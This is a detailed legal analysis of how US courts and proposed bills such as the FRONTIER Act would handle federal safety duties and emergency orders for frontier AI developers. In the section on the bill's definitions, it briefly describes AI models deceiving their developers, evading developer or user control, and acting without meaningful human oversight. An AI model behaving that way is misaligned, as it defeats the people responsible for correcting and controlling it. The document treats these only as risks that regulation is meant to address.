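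A developer with no federal contracts and few foreign customers would risk far less by refusing. One that publishes its weights would also be largely outside export controls. It could ignore the framework, stay out of the accord and release a model that had failed a biological weapons test, and the government would need a statute that let it block the release.

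## The major questions doctrine and the end of deference

When a developer challenges a government order in court, the judge has to decide whether Congress authorized it. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, which a majority opinion first named in 2022, the Court also expects clear authorization from Congress for executive actions of vast economic or political significance. Both changes make AI safety duties harder for the government to defend, because officials would have to base most of them on old, broadly worded statutes.

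### What replaced deference

For 40 years under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read the statute differently. This gave agencies an advantage in court when they applied old laws to new problems.

The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats, a cost the statute did not clearly impose on their fishery. The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to use their own judgment about whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and that they must find the best reading of a statute even when it is ambiguous.

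Congress can still leave choices to an agency by expressly telling it to define a term, or by using a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that gives it some latitude. The judge then decides how far that latitude extends and whether the agency reasoned sensibly within it. Judges may also find an agency's expert view persuasive, and rulings made under *Chevron* remain precedents.

The words "necessary or appropriate" in section 705 of the Defense Production Act give officials latitude over what to ask. But a judge would decide, without deferring to those officials, whether questions about biological weapons tests serve the administration of that act. A judge would likewise decide whether bystanders count as "consumers" under the Federal Trade Commission Act.

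The change matters less for export controls. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts most actions the Commerce Department takes under it from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on which *Loper Bright* rests. A challenger would usually have to argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder to prove. The dispute over model access depends partly on the meaning of "release" in the department's own regulations. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), judges may still defer to an agency's reading of its own unclear regulation, but only if the reading is a considered official position that does not unfairly surprise companies. Secretary Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which seemed to depart from the department's 2016 explanation of the word, would probably not qualify.

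Congress will have to keep *Loper Bright* in mind when it drafts new laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses how to define the term in light of the end of *Chevron* and the major questions doctrine. If a statute sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations, an agency cannot lower it when smaller models become dangerous. If the statute expressly tells the agency to update the threshold, a court should respect the agency's choice within the limits Congress set.

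### From cigarettes to power plants

The doctrine's best-known early case is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The Food and Drug Administration had decided to regulate tobacco. Its statute defined drugs to include articles, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", which describes nicotine well. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency anyway, noting that the agency had long denied having this power and that Congress had passed separate tobacco laws. The Court also doubted that Congress would have given the agency power over an industry of such economic and political significance in such general terms.

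Some scholars start the doctrine's history earlier. *More Major Questions Hypocrisy* (Leske, 2026) includes a 1980 case on benzene in the workplace, in which four justices refused to assume, without a clear mandate, that Congress had given the Secretary of Labor "unprecedented power over American industry".

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court turned these scattered statements into a named rule. The Environmental Protection Agency had planned to make power companies shift from coal toward cleaner sources, relying on its authority to set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The Court accepted that the plan could fit the literal meaning of those words, but said that so large a change needed clear congressional authorization. The agency had rarely used the provision, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program. A year later, the Court used the same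 reasoning to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

The government can win a case about a major policy. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court let the health department require vaccination for millions of health care workers under a general power to set safety conditions. On the same day, it blocked the workplace safety agency's vaccine-or-test rule for 84 million workers. The health department had long set detailed conditions for the facilities it funds, but the workplace agency had never adopted a public health rule of that kind.

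Justice Brett Kavanaugh has drawn four clues from these cases, and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett have used similar lists:

- whether officials have found a new power in an old statute
- how earlier officials read the statute
- whether the action fits the agency's mission and expertise
- whether the government relies on vague wording or a minor provision

### The tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, the Court decided whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President impose tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed duties of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the rate on most Chinese goods was 145 percent. The act lets a President "regulate" importation in an emergency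 but does not mention tariffs or duties.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The Court affirmed the judgment against the tariffs in a companion case, *V.O.S. Selections*, and ordered *Learning Resources* itself dismissed because the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court.

The six justices agreed that the power to regulate does not ordinarily include the power to tax. The government could not name another statute in which "regulate" includes that power. When Congress delegates tariff powers, it uses words such as "duty" and usually limits the rate, the duration or the procedure.

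The justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it, pointing out that no President had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs in almost 50 years and that the government claimed a power with no limit on amount or duration. They also refused to make an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes.

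Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Kagan counted nine verbs and 11 objects in the key provision, which combine to describe 99 actions a President can take. Apart from the one in dispute, none raises revenue. Jackson also relied on congressional committee reports, which described a power to control or freeze foreign property.

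Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that the authorization was clear enough because tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports and President Nixon had defended a 10 percent tariff under the same words in an earlier statute. He also argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress often gives the President broad discretion on purpose. Thomas argued in a separate dissent that Congress may delegate most of its powers over foreign trade.

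Only three justices joined the part of the opinion on major questions, so it does not bind lower courts. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) calls the rejection of an emergency exception a holding and suggests that challengers use it against sanctions and export restrictions. Challengers can cite it, but judges do not have to follow it. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, including Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who do not accept the doctrine at all. His count helps the government only a little, because those three still voted against the President.

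Gorsuch and Barrett also disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a constitutional safeguard that requires a clear statement from Congress, while Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute in context and thinks less obvious clues can be enough. In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, the law professor Ronald Levin concludes that Barrett's support is now "nominal at best" and that the doctrine may matter less than it seemed to. That may be right for foreign affairs, but in a domestic case the three dissenters might well apply the doctrine, and Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent.

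Lower courts have already drawn on different opinions. Troutner (2026) reports in *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* that one appeals judge seemed to read the ruling as requiring a clear statement, while another cited Kavanaugh's dissent. A federal court in Pennsylvania found that the administration's policy of detaining undocumented immigrants without bond hearings violated the doctrine.

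### The argument against safety duties

A developer could argue against the sample duty, or any safety duty based on an older statute, as follows:

1. Whether to impose safety duties on frontier AI is a question of vast economic and political significance.
2. The executive needs clear authorization from Congress to answer such a question.
3. The older statutes do not clearly authorize these duties.

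The government can dispute each step.

#### Whether a duty on a few companies is major

Judged by economic scale, a reporting duty is not a major question. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered only about 15 companies. Filing reports on tests that developers already run would cost very little compared with the sums in the Court's cases, such as $430 billion in student debt or the $15 trillion in trade deals that the government attributed partly to its tariffs.

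A developer would answer that the number of companies proves little. A few manufacturers made most American cigarettes when the Court decided *Brown & Williamson*, and the Court focused on the industry's importance and the breadth of the power the FDA claimed. Judges consider what a reading of the law would allow as well as the order before them. If the government may hold back one model that failed a biological weapons test, it may be able to hold back any model for reasons it chooses, which would give it broad power over a major industry.

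Courts can also use officials' own statements against them. Roberts quoted the government's boasts about what its tariffs would achieve. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, noted that President Biden described his 2023 AI order as the "most sweeping actions ever taken" to protect Americans from AI's risks. A developer challenging federal safety duties could quote that description in court.

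A court would probably treat the parts of the sample duty differently. The reporting requirement is modest, and the testing requirement is larger but still leaves the developer free to sell its model. The hold resembles licensing, so a court would be much more likely to find that it raises a major question, especially if it applied to every frontier model.

#### Who needs clear authorization

The major questions doctrine developed in cases about agency rules, but much of the pressure on AI developers has taken other forms. The tariff case makes it hard to argue that the President is exempt from the doctrine. Three justices applied it to his order, and the dissenters tested the order against the four clues before turning to their foreign affairs argument. The Ninth Circuit had said that the doctrine did not restrain the President, but only in its ruling on the contractor vaccine requirement,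 which has been withdrawn.

Whether the doctrine applies to orders against one company and to enforcement suits is less settled. In *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine*, Capozzi (2026) argues that it does, because otherwise an agency could avoid the doctrine by announcing a new duty in a lawsuit, where the rest of the industry has no chance to comment and the defendant may be liable for past conduct. He cites an 1897 enforcement case about railroad rates and a 1958 case in which the State Department had refused passports.

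In a 2024 article that Capozzi sets out to answer, Phillips and Baumann argued that the doctrine should apply only to rulemaking. Their view has some merit, since a judgment against one company depends on its facts and may cost the economy little. But Capozzi's argument is stronger where an agency sues to set a standard for everyone, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did with data security. It would be much weaker if the FTC sued over a single reckless release.

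National security is the most important possible exception. Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied the doctrine, or anything like it, to a foreign affairs statute. Capozzi's passport case is a possible counterexample, although it also concerned citizens' freedom to travel. Gorsuch's exception is narrower. He would relax the doctrine where the President has some constitutional power of his own over the subject, such as the armed forces, but not merely because an order has effects abroad.

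Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, applies Gorsuch's view to export controls and finds the result "more contested" than for tariffs. Controls on technology with clear military uses overlap with the President's role as commander in chief, but the President has no power of his own to stop a company from selling an ordinary commercial product abroad. On this view, the government would have a much stronger case for keeping a model from Chinese military intelligence than for keeping it from a Canadian law firm.

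#### Whether failed bills show absent power

Failed bills normally carry little weight in court, but Congress's repeated refusal to enact a similar program counted against the agency in *West Virginia*. Developers would point to the stalled Remote Access Security Act.

One stalled bill is weak evidence, since Congress has not "repeatedly declined" to enact it. BIS's lobbying for the bill would hurt the government's case more, because it resembles the FDA's long denial that it could regulate tobacco.

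Courts have also rejected this kind of argument. When the FTC sued Wyndham over its data security, the company cited *Brown & Williamson* and argued that Congress would not have needed to pass its later data security laws if the FTC already had power over the subject. The Third Circuit disagreed. A court might still side with the Third Circuit today, but it would also have to address *West Virginia*.

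A statute can authorize safety duties on AI developers without mentioning AI. Justice Gorsuch, who wants the strictest version of the doctrine, said that a phrase such as "monetary exactions on foreign imports" would have authorized tariffs. By the same reasoning, a law that let an agency require safety tests of dangerous software would probably cover a language model. Cases are harder when the statute names neither the technology nor the type of requirement.

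### Three claims compared

The clues affect the three main claims of power quite differently:

| Claim | Past practice | Fit with the agency's work | Wording | Foreign affairs argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under the Defense Production Act | Decades of industry surveys, nearly all one-time | Good | Expressly covers collecting information | Some, through national defense |
| Export control of access to a model | BIS long said that running software for a foreign customer was not an export | Good | No mention of remote access | Strong for military users, weak for ordinary customers |
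| FTC duty to test for weapons risks | Data security cases since 2005, none on weapons | Poor | General ban on "unfair" practices | None |

**An FTC duty to test** is the most vulnerable to the doctrine. It concerns domestic business, so the justices who would exempt foreign affairs have no reason to exempt it. The FTC would also be using a consumer protection law against a danger outside its expertise. The law firm MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* suggests that courts may doubt that Congress authorized AI regulation when it created the FTC in 1914. The date alone is a poor argument, because Congress banned "unfair" practices in general terms so that the Commission could deal with new ones. The doctrine therefore probably would not block a suit against a developer that released a model after it failed a test, but it could well block an industry-wide duty to test every new model.

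Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by two former Federal Communications Commission officials, warned that a judge could use the doctrine even to stop the FTC from enforcing the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. That seems unlikely, because suing companies over false promises is one of the FTC's traditional jobs, and the companies themselves decided what to promise.

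Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the June letter on model access an unprecedented use of export law, aimed at the mere use of a model. Just Security was more careful, writing that Commerce had often sent letters of this type but never one so broad. That breadth and the bureau's earlier statements would count against the government.

ECRA is a better basis for AI controls than IEEPA was for tariffs. Del Terzo notes that ECRA ties controls to specific categories of technology and requires review by several agencies, whereas IEEPA gives the President an open choice of remedies. But Commerce sent the Anthropic letter without interagency review. If Commerce skips the safeguards that make ECRA look specific, it loses some of the benefit of relying on the statute.

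This claim is less exposed to the major questions doctrine than the FTC's because the foreign affairs argument might keep the doctrine out of the case. But that argument would not make the letter lawful if access is not an export. As Kavanaugh explained, the doctrine matters only where the government would win on an ordinary reading of the statute. The ban on all foreign use may well fail on that reading, as the tariffs did for Kagan. This claim is therefore probably the most likely to lose in court.

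Reporting requirements under the Defense Production Act are the least exposed to a major questions challenge. Congress expressly authorized the collection of information, and Commerce has used the power for decades. A developer could argue that reporting with no end date is in effect a new power, but it would struggle to show that quarterly questions to a few companies transform the economy. An order under the same act to withhold a model from release would be much more vulnerable, because Title I is poorly suited to that purpose.

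The practical effect of these doctrines depends on who sues. Tariffs were easy to challenge because importers paid them immediately. Del Terzo observes that companies tend to avoid suing over export controls for fear of more scrutiny, and Anthropic did negotiate. If a company refuses to settle with the FTC, however, the agency has to defend its theory before a judge, so a developer could raise the major questions doctrine without suing its regulator.

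### The case for and against the doctrine

Leske argues that the doctrine moves power from Congress to judges, because a judge who demands more specific words overrides Congress's choice to write a broad law. He also argues that the founders' understanding of delegation does not support the doctrine, although the justices who apply it say they follow original meaning. Kagan made a more practical objection in *West Virginia*, that Congress knows it cannot foresee every problem and so gives agencies broad powers to deal with new and large ones.

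Her point applies strongly to AI. Lawfare notes that frontier laboratories often understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse do. Congress usually takes much longer to pass a law. The Brookings piece added that the doctrine's vague standards could leave companies unsure for years whether a regulator's rules would survive, which could discourage investment in the more responsible companies.

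The paper noted in 2023 that the Court had used the doctrine only against Biden's policies, and mentioned, with irony, the hope that it was merely a partisan tool. In 2026 three conservative justices used it against a Republican President's central trade policy. Three others did not, so the ruling does not prove that the doctrine is neutral, but it is no longer fair to say that it restrains only Democrats. The paper also went too far in suggesting that the doctrine endangers any AI law. None of the justices who relied on it in 2026 said that Congress could not grant the power in clear terms.

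One recommendation was that the government use its buying power instead, on the view that courts would find this difficult to block. Courts did block the vaccine requirement for federal contractors, so purchasing only partly avoids the problem.

Gorsuch defends the doctrine as a protection for Congress. He traces it to old rules about corporations and agents, including a 1786 English case in which a cutlers' company had seized a member's forks without express authority from Parliament. Barrett doubts that such cases justify a special rule. Gorsuch's best argument is that Congress has more trouble correcting a court that wrongly gives the President a power than one that wrongly denies it. If a court wrongly reads an old law to grant the power, Congress can take it back only by passing a new law, which the President can veto, whereas Congress can grant a wrongly denied power by an ordinary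 majority with his support.

That asymmetry is a good reason for caution about the hold, since a President who could stop dangerous models might also stop a critic's model. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a reporting duty, because a mistake there burdens companies with some paperwork, and the reports can alert the government to a danger in time. A judge who follows Barrett's approach could account for that difference more easily than one who demands a clear statement for both.

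Congress can pass a new law when courts block an executive action, as it did with TikTok. In 2020, federal judges blocked the restrictions that Trump had imposed on the app under IEEPA. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. The law came more than three and a half years after the first executive order.

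## Bills that would create the authority expressly

Congress can avoid most of these arguments by specifying which technology a law covers, what the government may order and which official may order it. In 2026 members of both parties proposed doing this for frontier AI. The most detailed bill is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party.

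### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. A frontier developer is any company that has trained such a model or started to. The bill applies even to companies with no federal contracts or foreign customers, so it covers the purely domestic developers that export law and emergency powers mostly miss. It also covers developers that publish their weights, because it counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it.

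The bill imposes duties in tiers as a company grows, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The financial thresholds count affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Money test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
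| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send Commerce regular summaries of the risks from internal use; register every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months on whether the company controls its risks adequately |

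Critical safety incidents include theft of the weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Most violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per day. A large developer that operates without registering owes $10,000 per day. The bill gives Commerce no grounds for rejecting a registration, so registration is not a form of licensing.

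A company must meet both financial tests to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent billions on training but had barely begun selling would owe only the lowest tier's duties, however dangerous its model. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors defend the focus on spending as a way to spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

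### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
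- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook with the same instructions, but apparently not a rival's chatbot. That would weaken an argument developers could make under the Federal Trade Commission Act, that competing models already provide the same dangerous help.

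An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This wording is likely to cause disputes because it requires the risk, not the harm, to be present or impending. The government could argue that a model that could help a terrorist today already poses a present risk. A developer would reply, probably with the better argument, that this reading makes "imminent" pointless, since almost any catastrophic risk from a finished model would qualify.

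### Who writes the rules

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue notice-and-comment rules on three subjects: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, licenses for verification organizations, and which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties. The sponsors call this authority "narrow" in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

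The Under Secretary may raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring that model under the act.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike every other Under Secretary in the department. The essay calls this a naming quirk, because an earlier draft gave most of the same work to the director of CAISI, the government's testing center, whom the Secretary would also have appointed. The bill does not mention CAISI. The lack of Senate confirmation matters most for the rules and the licenses, because the emergency power belongs to the Secretary, whom the Senate confirms.

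### An emergency order, step by step

Under section 8 of the bill, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The process runs as follows:

1. **Warning.** A verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act on other information.
2. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days.
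3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. **Final order.** While the provisional order is still in effect, the Secretary may issue a final one with a written finding and the facts behind it. If Commerce has published methods for assessing the risk, the Secretary must apply them first. The order lasts 90 days and is renewable for 90 days at a time, each time on a new finding.
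5. **Rescission.** Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.
6. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The judge may set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.
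7. **Penalties.** Violating an order costs up to $10 million per day. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison.

Instead of ordering a full stop, the Secretary could restrict only certain users, uses or means of access, or allow a release with specified safeguards. The order also applies to modified versions of the model and, normally, to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

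Developers would have the least protection while an order is provisional. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the order until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer could therefore spend 45 days under an order that no judge had examined, more than twice as long as Fable was offline in June 2026. The Secretary would, however, have to disclose the information behind the order, send it to Congress within three days, and let the order lapse if the evidence did not support it. Anthropic, by contrast, received only a letter that gave no end date or conditions for lifting the controls.

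For open-weight models, section 8 is useful mainly before release. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but it could not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

### The only federal route

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a limit unless it expressly referred to section 8. A limit imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue for a court ruling that it is unenforceable.

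How the clause would affect a letter like the one Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic would depend on the letter's reasons. Commerce could say that the reason he gave, diversion to foreign military intelligence, is an ordinary export concern, and continue to use export law. But the clause applies if imminent catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the ground for the action, and a developer could cite a public statement like David Sacks's about a cyber weapon to argue that the export letter was really an emergency order. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate" the controls it withdrew, so the question could easily come up again.

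The clause would help a developer even if the developer lost its case, because it would provide a right to sue that export law mostly denies. It might also apply to informal pressure, such as the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, because it covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model.

It also gives officials an odd incentive to understate a danger. Officials who call a danger catastrophic and imminent must follow section 8, with its findings, hearings and deadlines. They can still try the older statutes if they describe the same danger as serious but less than catastrophic. Each side would also have reason to change its reading of "imminent" from case to case. The government, for example, would want a broad meaning when defending an emergency order and a narrow one when defending an export control.

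### The sample duty under the bill

Suppose a large frontier developer has trained the model in the sample duty. Section 4(a) of the bill is the source of the test. It requires a safety framework that sets risk thresholds and describes how the developer checks each model against them. The framework must cover biological weapons because they fall within the definition of catastrophic risk, and the developer must "comply with" the framework. The developer designs the test, subject to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

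Section 4(d) requires the developer to publish its risk assessments and their results before or at the same time as the release. The developer may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must then send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The agency could receive that copy on the day of the release, which would leave it no time to review the results first.

The bill is weakest on withholding models that fail testing. The framework must explain how the developer uses test results to decide whether to release a model, but the bill does not itself forbid releasing one that fails. If the framework commits the developer to withholding such a model, releasing it would violate the duty to comply with the framework, and the Attorney General could seek daily penalties and an injunction. The FTC can similarly punish broken safety promises, but under the bill a developer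 cannot avoid enforcement by publishing nothing. However, the developer could loosen its framework shortly before the release and publish its justification up to 30 days later, as long as the new version still met the minimum requirements. If the framework allowed the release, only an emergency order could stop it.

A developer in the lowest tier would have no duty to test. It would have to publish any assessments made under its framework, but the bill would not require it to have a framework.

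### The other proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would have required them to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. These requirements would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. CAISI would have overseen them with $300 million in funding. Its tasks would also have included voluntary guidelines on AI security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

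*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but judged it harmful overall because it would displace state laws. Most arguments over the draft were about those state laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the co-chairs of a House commission on AI as saying that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Two of them, Democrats Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer, have since introduced bills of their own.

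On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would add corrective orders and a Senate-confirmed official, and would let states keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not published bill text by late November, so it is unclear how serious a weakness would have to be before the government could order a correction.

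Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on November 10 with Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, comes closest to the whole sample duty. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model and its safety tests before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. The bill is in substance a licensing requirement, though a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

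The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would place testing under the Department of Energy. It also uses the 10^26 threshold, and the department could propose changing it, but only Congress could approve the change. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to take part in the evaluations and supply code, training data and weights on request. They would have to comply before releasing a model, which appears to mean cooperating with the evaluation, so a developer that cooperated might still be able to release a model with a bad result. The department would also draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight.

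Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, deals with models already in use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026), companies would have to remain able to shut down their systems and report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that offers its system to others would be covered only if it earned at least $500 million from that system the year before, so the bill could hardly restrict a new model. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the hacking of Hugging Face. That hack began in a test, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

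Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if a federal judge in Washington approved a request from the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* adds that evaluators would have to report an impending danger to Commerce within 72 hours. The article also mentions a much harsher proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders, which would set a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence.

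In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what standard | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Order of up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI, relying on licensed auditors | Compliance with the developer's own safety plan | Mainly fines |
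| American AI Security Act | NSA | Ability to assist cyberattacks or certain weapons | Review of up to 60 days, then release on the agency's conditions |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Cooperation with mandatory evaluations | No release without compliance |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Slowdown or shutdown order |
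| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Court order |

### Private verifiers or a government agency

The FRONTIER Act would have private verification organizations do most of the detailed checking. Each organization would propose its own methods, and Commerce would license it only after finding those methods adequate. Commerce would have to revoke the license if models the organization had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the organization had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to act.

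Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than a regulator could rewrite its rules. Gottheimer, by contrast, thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* also sees a conflict of interest in Anthropic's draft because laboratories could pay their evaluators. The FRONTIER Act raises the same concern because developers would choose and hire their own verifiers, although Commerce would have to write conflict-of-interest rules. Fathom says verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the bill shields them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves willful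 misconduct, so their accountability would come almost entirely from the threat of losing their license.

The bill combines private verification with government oversight. Commerce could order extra assessments and see the unredacted reports, and only the Secretary could stop a model. Private verifiers seem well suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures. Gottheimer's point is stronger for biological weapons, where a good test may depend on classified knowledge of what an attacker would still need. Mandatory private verification could also start long after the bill became law, because a very large developer would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for clients.

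### Correcting problems early

If a verifier finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about it. The verifier gives an opinion on that response, the developer reports to Commerce, and a redacted version of the assessment goes on the developer's website. The bill does not clearly let Commerce order the developer to fix the problem. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have tools for closing gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." Trahan's proposed corrective orders seem to address this lack of authority.

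Power to act before harm occurs would prevent more of it, since a weak safeguard is much easier to repair before a release than after an attack. But that power would also cover far more cases, and officials could use it to interfere with a product they disliked. Anthropic's draft has the strongest guard against such misuse, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. That protects developers well but could be slow if a dangerous model is already in use.

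Truthout criticizes the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in Anthropic's draft, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same number. The threshold concerns foreseeable risk, so the government could act before anyone dies. But it could leave out a model that repeatedly causes smaller harms, because the bill's threshold applies to the damage from a single incident. A reasonable compromise would keep the high threshold for stopping a model and set a lower one for ordering a specific repair, with a quick appeal to a court.

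### Protecting employees who report problems

The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act does not. As *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes, the bill would require Commerce to set up a confidential channel for incident reports, open to any member of the public, including employees. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore slightly overstates its objection that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. But nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee who used the channel.

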